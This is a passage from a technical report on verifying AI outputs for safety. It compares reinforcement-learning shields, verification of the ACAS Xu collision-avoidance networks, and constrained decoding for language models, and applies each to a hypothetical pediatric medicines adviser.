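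They also suggest letting the agent submit several actions in order of preference. The shield carries out the first safe one and picks its own action only if all of the agent's are unsafe.

### What happened in the first experiments

The 2017 paper reports tests of shields in four simulated settings: grid worlds, a car, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. The shorter version that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018 covers only the post-posed shield and replaces Seaquest with a Pac-Man game.

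| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Hitting walls, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and faster learning |
| Car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | No crashes; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry or switching the valve too soon | Best policy reached much sooner |
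| Seaquest | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without any divers | No violations, and about the same performance |
| Pac-Man | Colliding with the ghost | Maze cleared from the first episode |

Computing a shield took less than seven seconds in every case where the papers give a time. In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, although one trained with the ordinary penalty did. Penalties also didn't help in a larger grid with a moving opponent, where the only agent to find the best route submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

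These results are good evidence for using a shield, but they do not show which form is better, because they mainly compare shielded agents with unshielded ones. The tasks also favoured shields. In the grid worlds, for instance, the abstraction matched the environment exactly.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of restricting an agent to safe actions. Masking lets the agent choose only from the safe set, as a preemptive shield does. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be chosen at random from the safe set or supplied by a backup controller. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one. The paper's literature search found 47 works with hard safety guarantees, and replacement was the most common method.

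They compared the three methods on two simulated control tasks. The agent had to balance a pendulum upright or hold a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances of limited size. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. All three methods used the same set of safe states, so differences in performance came from how each method kept the agent in that set.

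| | Masking | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | None | None | None |
| Average reward on the quadrotor | Lower than replacement | Highest | Lower than replacement |
| How often it intervened | Measured differently | Less often than projection | More often than replacement |
| Main difficulty | Describing the safe set when actions are continuous | Choosing a good replacement | Solving an optimisation problem at each step |

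Without any of the three methods, agents still broke the safety rules after their performance had levelled off. The rewards in the table come from training without a penalty for unsafe choices. Adding one improved both replacement and projection, and both then did better than the average unprotected agent. In the larger grid world, though, penalties led to worse routes, so the effect of a penalty seems to depend on the task.

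To compare how much each method intervened, Krasowski and colleagues measured the share of steps on which replacement and projection each changed the agent's action. Masking never changes an action, so for masking they measured the size of the safe set relative to its size when the system is in balance. They report that replacement relied on its safety mechanism less than projection or masking did, but only the comparison with projection uses the same measure.

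The lower reward for masking should not count against prior restrictions in general. The quadrotor's controls are mostly continuous, so the agent can choose any thrust within a range. To mask such actions, the researchers had to represent the safe set as a box centred on the full range, which can exclude many safe actions. They found masking effective and easy to implement when the actions formed a discrete list. An adviser that chooses from numbered options falls into this easier case.

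Projection had more basic problems. The nearest safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe set, and taking it tends to leave the agent fewer safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe choices in a row could therefore shrink the set quickly. Small numerical errors also made some of the optimisation problems unsolvable, so projection needed its own backup. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineers already have a suitable mathematical description of the system.

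Later work is more favourable to projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares treating the correction as part of the environment with building it into the agent's policy. When many different unsafe actions are corrected to the same safe one, the agent learns little about which of them was better, and this problem affects the policy version more. With suitable improvements, though, that version could match or beat the other. The finding makes projection more usable, but it doesn't show that projection is better than replacement.

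According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a post-posed shield that waits until the agent is about to do something unsafe may also make the system oscillate at the boundary of the safe set or force the agent into safe but poor actions. The paper proposes making the shield more predictive, which again moves work from the moment of correction to an earlier stage.

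Shields do not always speed up learning. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training and testing but learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded one in most environments. The gap was largest in two tasks where the direct route was too dangerous. The unshielded agent took that route immediately, while the shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way around lava. A shield probably speeds up learning when it removes useless actions and slows it down when it removes the easiest way to earn reward.

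### When the model is learned or wrong

All of these guarantees need a model of the environment, and building one by hand takes expertise. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for a family of simulated grid worlds. Its software generates a model from the environment, calculates the risk of every action in every state before training starts, and then masks the unsafe actions. In one task, the agent must pass a slippery cliff where it has a 10% chance of sliding north or south. The software can get this number right because it reads the simulator, so nobody can generate a model of a real cliff or a real patient in the same way.

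An error about what is possible can invalidate a shield altogether. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) deals with agents that see only part of their situation. Its method does not require exact probabilities, but the paper warns that a shielded agent may break its specification if the model's graph, the set of possible transitions between states, differs from that of the real environment. In the tank example, a model without a 3-litre surge has the wrong graph, even if it describes ordinary days accurately.

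*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns the model from samples. For each probability, it learns a range that contains the true value with high confidence, rather than a single estimate, and then builds a shield that allows for the whole range. If the graph of possible transitions is also unknown, the method needs as input the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Without this lower limit, no finite number of samples can show that an unseen transition is impossible. For example, a transition with a 1% chance of occurring in each sample has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 samples.

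*ProSh* (2025) does without an explicit model. A learned component, the critic, estimates the future safety cost of each action, and the shield adjusts the agent's choices to keep that cost within a budget. The guarantee has a margin of error, or slack, of

κ = γ<sub>c</sub>Δ<sub>b</sub> / (1 − γ<sub>c</sub>),

where Δ<sub>b</sub> is the critic's error and γ<sub>c</sub> is the weight on costs one step further into the future. With γ<sub>c</sub> = 0.99, the slack is 99 times the critic's error. It shrinks to zero as the critic becomes exact, but an untrained critic can be badly wrong, and an untrained agent is when a shield has most to do.

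In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system updates its model and its shield every 1,000 episodes by default. The researchers count unsafe episodes during training, which is the right measure for a shield that is still learning what is dangerous. The default shield is pessimistic about anything uncertain. This reduces early accidents, but an agent that is not allowed to try a route cannot collect evidence that the route is safe.

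This newer work lets shields handle a wider range of problems but weakens the guarantee. If the model is correct, the agent never breaks the specification, but if the model is learned, the designer can claim at most a low probability of breaking it or a limit on the expected penalty.

### From a sequence of actions to a piece of advice

The main lesson of the tank example applies to advice whenever one message commits the user to several steps. Suppose a child had doses of acetaminophen at 4 pm and 8 pm, and at midnight the model drafts "give a dose now and repeat it at 4 am and 8 am". A verifier that checks only the next dose would pass the draft, because the midnight dose is the third. But the whole plan gives five doses in 16 hours, which breaks the four-dose limit. A closed list has the same problem if one of its options is an overnight schedule.

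The adviser doesn't need to look ahead if every answer recommends at most one dose and it keeps an accurate count. It can always respond to the next message with a referral, or recommend emergency care if there is a warning sign, so an earlier answer never leaves it without a permitted option. In the game's terms, every safe state is a winning state. This is a good reason to avoid advice that runs over several steps.

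A shield's guarantee about outcomes does not carry over to advice, because an adviser doesn't control the parent as a shield controls the valve. The parent may misread the dose or ignore the answer. If the abstraction lets the parent do anything, the winning region is empty, because a parent can give a double dose after any advice. The hospital group could assume that parents follow the advice exactly, but then the guarantee fails if one doesn't. Safety dominance is achievable because it covers only what the adviser delivers, but it therefore guarantees less about the child than a shield guarantees about the tank.

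Some methods for correcting an unsafe choice suit advice poorly. Replacing it with a random safe action worked well for the quadrotor, but when a draft answer to a father fails the check, the system should not choose at random between advising rest and advising an ambulance. Projection needs a measure of distance, and medical advice has no obvious one. If the model drafts 10 mL for a boy whose permitted dose is 7.5 mL, changing the number to 7.5 gives the nearest permitted answer. But the model may have suggested 10 mL because the father's message gave a different weight from the one in the record. In that case, someone should check the weight first. A fixed fallback, the equivalent of the backup controller, is safer.

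Ranked choices carry over more easily. The model could submit three drafts in order of preference, and the system could send the first that passes the check. Submitting several choices is harmless in a shield because the check is exact, but with an unsound verifier, extra drafts carry the same risk as retries.

The findings about learning speed are irrelevant to a model that has finished training, but they would matter if the hospital group later trained its model on conversations that had passed through the verifier. Rewarding the model for the fallback gives it no incentive to stop drafting forbidden advice, so good results with the verifier in place would be weak evidence of how the model would behave without it.

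## ACAS Xu: neural-network advice to aircraft, with a verified fallback

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise aircraft how to avoid others nearby. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing it to succeed TCAS, the system that large commercial aircraft have to carry. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns, and most research on it deals with this turn advice.

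*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists the seven inputs that ACAS Xu takes in once a second: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system then gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

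### Why the list must depend on the situation

A neural network that scores these five advisories can only output one of them, but it can still pick the wrong one. If S(x) contained all five advisories in every situation, ACAS Xu would automatically have safety dominance, but so would a system that always advised a strong left turn.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) tests requirements that show what a useful S(x) looks like. When an intruder is close and approaching from the left, the only acceptable advice is "strong right". When a nearby intruder is ahead and to the right, it is "strong left", even if the previous advice was a weak right turn. When an intruder is straight ahead and closing, S(x) excludes "clear of conflict" but includes all four turns.

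A few requirements like these leave S(x) undefined in most situations. To define it everywhere, engineers can either treat an existing set of answers as correct or work out from the physics which advisories prevent a collision.

### The table and the networks that imitate it

ACAS Xu already has a set of answers in a large lookup table. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. They scored every advisory by the expected penalty for what might follow. In flight, the system finds the nearest stored situation and gives the advisory with the best score.

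The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still need over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues put the practical limit for older certified aircraft computers at about 120 MB, and trained a network that reproduces the scores in 2.4 MB. With an ordinary training objective, the network gave the same turn advice as the table in only 72–74% of cases. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the best advisory raised this to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out jumps between stored situations.

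A later version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these networks with the table. The networks agreed with it in 92–99% of situations where the table gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it gave a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from a difference in versions, since the networks were probably copies of a smaller table than the five in this comparison, each of which has nearly 90 million situations. Still, average agreement can be high even when agreement is poor in the situations that matter most.

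### Safe regions for advisories

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) started from the physics of aircraft motion. They studied the vertical advice that ACAS X gives pilots, not the turns that ACAS Xu advises. They aimed to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

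For each advisory, they derived a safe region, the set of situations in which following the advisory prevents such a collision. Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot may climb faster than that, so the calculation uses the slowest climb that still complies: accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity, then hold 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft that starts in level flight reaches this rate after about three seconds, and from then on its height gain after t seconds is about

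h(t) = 25t − 39 feet.

Suppose an intruder in level flight is 5,500 feet ahead and the gap is closing at 500 feet per second. The two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds, when the climbing aircraft has gained 211 feet. The intruder will then be at least 100 feet below the climbing aircraft only if it started no more than 111 feet above it. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the gain is only 86 feet, and the intruder must have started at least 14 feet below. An intruder that starts 50 feet above is therefore in the safe region if the pilot reacts at once, but not if the pilot takes five seconds.

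S(x) is then the set of advisories whose safe regions contain x. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a system giving only these advisories never causes or allows a near mid-air collision. The proof assumes, among other things, that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the encounter starts inside a safe region.

They then checked the table in a development version of ACAS X, which stored scores for 648 billion combinations of inputs. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed. Among the 196 billion situations with no previous alert, they found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

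Many of these were harmless because ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. A second test therefore accepted an advisory if a later one could still prevent the collision, much like the winning region of a shield. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. The higher figure is 0.14% of all the combinations. The tests are conservative, so failing one does not prove that a collision would follow.

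In one counterexample to the first test, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. If both maintain these rates, they pass after 20 seconds, about 560 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off and receives no further advice, the gap shrinks to about 30 feet. The ACAS X team had found the same fault in simulations and was correcting it. A verifier that used this table as S(x) would have accepted the advice.

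### Proofs about a network

A network's inputs vary continuously, so no finite set of tests covers them all. Katz and colleagues built a program, also called Reluplex, that can prove properties over a whole range of inputs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal nodes that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which of the two each node does reduces the network to linear equations that a standard method can solve. But 300 nodes allow 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, so Reluplex splits the problem into cases only when it has to. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it rules out every input, the property holds.

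| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cost score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in those conditions | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| The answer is never "clear of conflict" with an intruder close and straight ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Held for all |
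| The network gives one particular advisory throughout a region (four properties) | 1 each | Held for all |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the answer is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The successful proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that their implementation is strictly sound.

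Some of these properties may not be right for every situation. Boniol and colleagues tested them on the table itself and found that several fail. For example, the rule that a close intruder approaching from the left calls for "strong right" holds when the previous advice was "clear of conflict", the case Katz and colleagues tested, but fails when the previous advice was a weak or strong right turn. Either the table is wrong in those cases or the rule is too simple, and somebody has to decide which before either can serve as S(x).

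A correct proof about a single answer can have little to do with safety. One property that held for all 42 networks is that they never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and the two aircraft are flying towards each other at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. But at a closing speed of about 1,940 feet per second, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. If they are at the same altitude, no turn at 3 degrees per second can prevent a near mid-air collision.

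### Proofs about the closed loop

Each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path, which changes the network's next input. A proof that ACAS Xu prevents collisions has to cover this whole cycle, which engineers call a closed loop.

Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed favorable conditions for the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

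The researchers worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, one second at a time. They divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and looked for earlier situations that could have led to each group, keeping only those in which the networks would have given the advice needed to lead there. To make the search finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network. If a chain of situations reached back beyond 60,760 feet, where the system first becomes active, it was a complete route to a collision.

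The search usually found such a route in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting points without rounding, the original networks also failed. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but still could not get away. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path.

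Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, but the proof covers only the version of the networks with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a case where following the original networks' advice leads to a collision.

Random testing would have missed much of this. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07 collisions, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. In every collision in these simulations, the aircraft using the networks was flying at 452 feet per second or less.

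These results show that the networks are unsafe in some situations. Bak and Tran did not test the table, so their results do not show whether it would have done better.

### Using the networks only where they match the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a system that treats the lookup table as the reference for correct advice and uses neural networks only where they provably agree with it. Elsewhere, the system uses a stored extract of the table, called the safety net.

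To build it, they divide the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. Within a box, S(x) is the set of advisories that the table gives at the corners. The networks pass if every advisory they could give anywhere in the box belongs to that set:

decisions<sub>networks</sub>(box) ⊆ decisions<sub>table</sub>(box).

A fast program called DeepPoly tests each box first. It overestimates the range of outputs a network might produce, so it can confirm that a box passes but cannot prove that one fails. Reluplex and a similar program then check the boxes that DeepPoly could not confirm. Any box that fails goes into the safety net.

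| Settled before flight | Decided in flight |
|---|---|
| The table, and therefore S(x) for each box | Which box the current situation falls in |
| The networks and the boxes in which they pass | Whether a network or the safety net answers |
| The table entries in the safety net | Which permitted advisory the aircraft receives |

Damour and colleagues tried this with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and the slower programs took 48 to 63 hours. Judging from the storage figures, at 24 bytes per box, the older networks failed in about 41,000 boxes and two newly trained designs failed in about 170 each.

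Letting the speeds vary would give 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the slower programs would need eight to ten months. Damour and colleagues argue that their fixed speeds are usually the worst case because slower aircraft get similar advice. This is hard to reconcile with Bak and Tran's simulated same-altitude collisions, in which the aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. Bak and Tran used different, older networks, but the trial by Damour and colleagues left out the kind of encounter in which those networks did worst.

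This design falls between prior restriction and output checking. In flight, the system inspects only the input and relies on engineers having already checked every answer the network could give in that box. The guarantee therefore holds only for one fixed set of networks, whereas safety dominance covers any behaviour of the model. If a memory fault altered a network in flight, the system could deliver an advisory outside S(x). Comparing each answer with the permitted set would prevent this, but the aircraft would also have to store those sets.

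### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance designs let an unverified component operate under the supervision of a trusted one. The best-known example, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler controller that is verified, and a trusted monitor that switches control between them. ADMITBench, a benchmark for industrial decisions, draws on the same architecture.

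The monitor has to switch while the verified controller can still keep the system safe. In the head-on encounter above, switching only once the intruder was 1,800 feet away would be too late. Choosing when to switch therefore takes the same kind of look-ahead as building a shield.

The system Damour and colleagues propose follows this pattern only in part. It switches to its backup when the networks' advice is unproven in a box, not when a collision is becoming likely. The backup is the table, which has official standing but has not been proven to prevent every collision. Where the boxes have been checked, the combined system matches the table as closely as the test requires, and any dangerous advice in the table remains.

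The hospital group could use the same method if its model saw only the child's record. It could run the model on all 7,020 possible records, with any randomness turned off, and use the model's choice only where the board approved it. But it could also store the 7,020 approved answers and do without the model. The method becomes impractical once the model reads the parent's own words, because there are far too many possible messages to check.

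### Certification, and a table small enough to keep

Even this restricted use of networks is hard to certify. Pagetti (2022), in a presentation to a certification working group, calls ACAS Xu the simplest situation because the networks imitate a table that is treated as correct. Few uses of machine learning have such a reference. Even so, the certification argument by Damour and colleagues contains 120 elements, including claims and pieces of evidence.

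Existing aviation standards assume that engineers can trace software back to written requirements, which is difficult for a network that learned from data. According to Aviation Today (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first usable guidance for machine learning in April 2021. It covered only Level 1 applications, which assist a person. Meanwhile, a joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was drafting an industry standard. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* based its arguments for ACAS Xu on that unfinished draft. In 2026, Boniol and colleagues still described the lookup tables, not the networks, as the certified form of the system's logic.

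Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees with identical branches merged, to store the tables' advice. Each diagram takes between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, down from 944 MB for the original table, and gives exactly the same advisory in every stored situation. By their figures, networks with a safety net need 65 MB or more per table. Because the diagrams contain nothing learned from data, they should also avoid the main obstacle to certifying the networks.

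The diagram saves space partly by leaving out the scores, but ACAS Xu needs them when there are several intruders, because it combines the scores for each intruder before choosing an advisory. It also averages scores over several likely positions when the sensors are uncertain. Two systems can choose the same advisory for every single position and still choose different ones after averaging, if one scores the second-best advisory much closer to the best. Proofs that compare only the final advisories, including those behind the safety net, do not cover these cases.

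## Constrained decoding: letting a language model write only permitted outputs

An ACAS Xu network can output only five advisories, but a language model can write any text. It builds an answer one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program called the decoder picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the decoder picks a special token that ends the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

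Before each pick, constrained decoding removes every token that cannot lead to a permitted answer. This is called masking, the same term used when a shield removes unsafe actions. Suppose the medicines adviser may write only "Rest and fluids", "Ask a pharmacist" or "Call an ambulance". At the first step, the decoder keeps "Rest", "Ask" and "Call" and removes the rest of the vocabulary. Once it has picked "Ask", only " a pharmacist" can follow. The decoder can never pick "ibuprofen", however high a probability the model gives it.

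Let w be the text so far, and let V(w) be the set of tokens after which a permitted answer is still possible. If the model gives token v the probability P(v | w), the decoder picks each v in V(w) with probability

P(v | w) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the total probability of the tokens in V(w).

### From a menu to a grammar

A fixed menu is the simplest constraint. The next simplest is a schema, which describes a record with named fields and the values each field may take. The adviser's schema could have one field for the type of advice and another for the dose in millilitres, and the decoder would allow only doses from the dosing table. Most such records use JSON, a standard text format for data.

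If the schema restricts each field separately, it can permit combinations that make no sense, such as emergency care with a dose of 7.5 mL. A grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings, can prevent this, for example by allowing a dose only after the words "Give acetaminophen". *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual mechanism, in which a parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. This used to slow generation down, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained decoding.

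A grammar that stays the same for every request cannot express S(x), because the right dose depends on the child. If the grammar accepts any number as the dose, it accepts both 7.5 and 75. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in computer code, where a model often refers to things that don't exist. In one test, all 90 database queries were grammatically correct but named a column missing from the database.

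Their system rebuilds the relevant part of the grammar as the model writes, so the model can use only names that exist at that point. This raised the share of queries that returned the right result from 76% to 100%, but slowed generation by 17.3% on average compared with no constraint. The medicines adviser could use the same method. The governance layer would work out the permitted dose from the child's record, and the grammar would contain only that number.

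### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that every completed output has the permitted form. After the decoder picks each token, the text can still become a permitted string, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves formally. The decoder can end the answer only when the text is already a permitted string. Safety dominance requires that every string the grammar accepts also be in S(x).

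The guarantee covers only completed outputs and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, does not ensure that the model finishes. In tests described below, Qwen3.5-27B produced a readable JSON record only 93.8% of the time on one task even with masking, probably because the other answers reached the length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) proposes masking any token that would make it impossible to finish the answer within the remaining length. The adviser can also hold back unfinished text and send the fallback instead.

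The software that enforces the constraint can also fail. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other constrained-decoding tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs. If the list of permitted answers is short, the hospital group can easily guard against this by checking that the finished answer is on the list before sending it.

Even when everything works, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the content suits the person asking. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models, describes the problem as "wrong answer, valid schema". For example, in *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick forced GPT-5.4 nano to write in XML, another data format, and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." in the answer field. It did not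 have this problem in JSON, and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and constraint.

A free-text explanation field is a bigger problem for an adviser, because the model can recommend ibuprofen there and the record will still have the permitted form.

### How masking can change the answer

Masking can also make a model output a permitted answer that it would rarely have written without masking. Suppose the only permitted strings are "Aa" and "Bb". The model starts with "A" 90% of the time, but then adds "a" only 1% of the time. It starts with "B" 10% of the time, and then adds "b" 90% of the time. Without a constraint, it writes "Aa" in 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of drafts, "Bb" in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, and a forbidden string in the other 90.1%.

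A system can get a permitted answer by discarding forbidden drafts and trying again. It then delivers "Bb" in 9/9.9, or about 91%, of cases. With masking, the decoder keeps both "A" and "B" because each can lead to a permitted string. It picks "A" 90% of the time, and only "a" is available after that, so it delivers "Aa" in 90% of cases.

| Method | "Aa" | "Bb" | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.9% | 9% | 90.1% |
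| Discard and retry | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |
| Mask each token | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Both methods keep the output within the permitted answers, but the difference between them could matter a great deal to a parent. Suppose a model is about to write "Give ibuprofen", and the permitted answers are "Give 7.5 mL of acetaminophen" and "Ask a pharmacist". The decoder allows "Give" because a permitted answer starts with that word, but the model can then finish only with the acetaminophen dose, so the parent is told to give acetaminophen because the model was about to recommend ibuprofen.

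In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show the effect with a real model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the decoder picked 0 first, 00000 was the only string left.

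The correction requires c(w), the probability that the model would reach a permitted string if it continued freely from w. Park and colleagues call this expected future grammaticality. To match the results of discarding and retrying, the decoder should weight each token by its probability times the value of c after that token. Ordinary masking in effect treats every c above zero as 1. In the example, c(A) is 0.01 and c(B) is 0.9, so the correct weights are 0.009 for A and 0.09 for B.

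Calculating c exactly is usually impractical because it depends on everything the model might write next. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from repeated samples. It starts with c = 1 for both letters, like ordinary masking. If the first sample is "Aa", the algorithm finds that 99% of the probability after A went to forbidden tokens, so it lowers c(A) to 0.01. The weights become 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, and the next sample is "Bb" with probability 91.7%. After sampling "Bb", it lowers c(B) to 0.9, which gives the exact probability of 90.9%. Its estimates never fall below the true values, and with enough samples they converge to them.

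Long outputs can require many samples. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands before it starts to converge, while discarding and retrying has no limit on the number of attempts. When the decoder meets a forbidden token, masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) offers a compromise that goes back part of the way.

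The medicines adviser can avoid the problem more easily. If each option is a single-token number and the decoder stops after it, the model chooses the option in one step, so no earlier token can force it into the wrong one. This is a good reason to have the model return "2" and let the system look up the approved sentence.

Even with numbers, a model that would otherwise give a forbidden answer still has to pick a permitted one. The decoder can detect this from Z(w), the total probability of the permitted tokens. If Z(w) is very low, the model would probably have written something else without the constraint. The hospital group could send the fallback in such cases, but it would have to find a suitable threshold for Z(w) by testing.

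### Whether constraints harm reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether constraints also make models reason worse. The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared ordinary prose with JSON and other formats on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and also on GPT-4o mini. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, GPT-4o mini scored 94.6% in prose, 87.0% in a general JSON mode and 91.7% with an exact schema. When it had to join the last letters of several words, it scored 83.1% in prose, 76.0% in JSON mode and 86.1% with the schema.

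Part of the damage occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response on the last-letter task, so the reasoning came too late to help. But Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on a task of choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the narrower choice of answers prevented errors. Choosing a diagnosis is closer to the adviser's task than arithmetic is, but all of these models are now old.

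Later work gave different explanations. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can fall significantly when a model's tokens don't line up with the symbols in the grammar. In its reply, *Say What You Mean* (2024), dottxt blamed unfair comparisons between the constrained and unconstrained tests. According to Lee and colleagues, *CRANE* (2025) proves that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason first, can solve only problems solvable by a fixed-depth circuit. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) measures how well tools produce valid records, which Lee and colleagues treat as separate from whether the constraint makes answers worse.

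Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four commercial ones on mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. On the three reasoning tasks, the open-weight models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when masking also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the prompt.

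Without masking, three of the four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or nothing on average when asked for a format. Lee and colleagues cannot tell why, since the companies do not publish how they trained the models.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026), by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, is more favourable to masking. They tested ten open-weight models on reasoning tasks with and without masking, keeping the prompt and format the same. In some tests, an eleventh model extracted the answers. The masks enforced the format and also restricted the answer itself, for example to non-negative integers. The table gives some of their GSM8K scores.

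| Model | JSON throughout, no mask | JSON throughout, masked | Free reasoning then JSON, no mask | Free reasoning then JSON, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |

Without the mask, a program could read only 0.2% of Gemma's JSON answers, and Nguyen and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, so Gemma's jump from 0% to 86.7% does not mean that masking taught it arithmetic. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted text, to measure reasoning separately from formatting. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the difference between their results. The scoring by Nguyen and colleagues is more relevant for software that needs a readable answer. Both groups attribute most of the loss in reasoning to the prompt.

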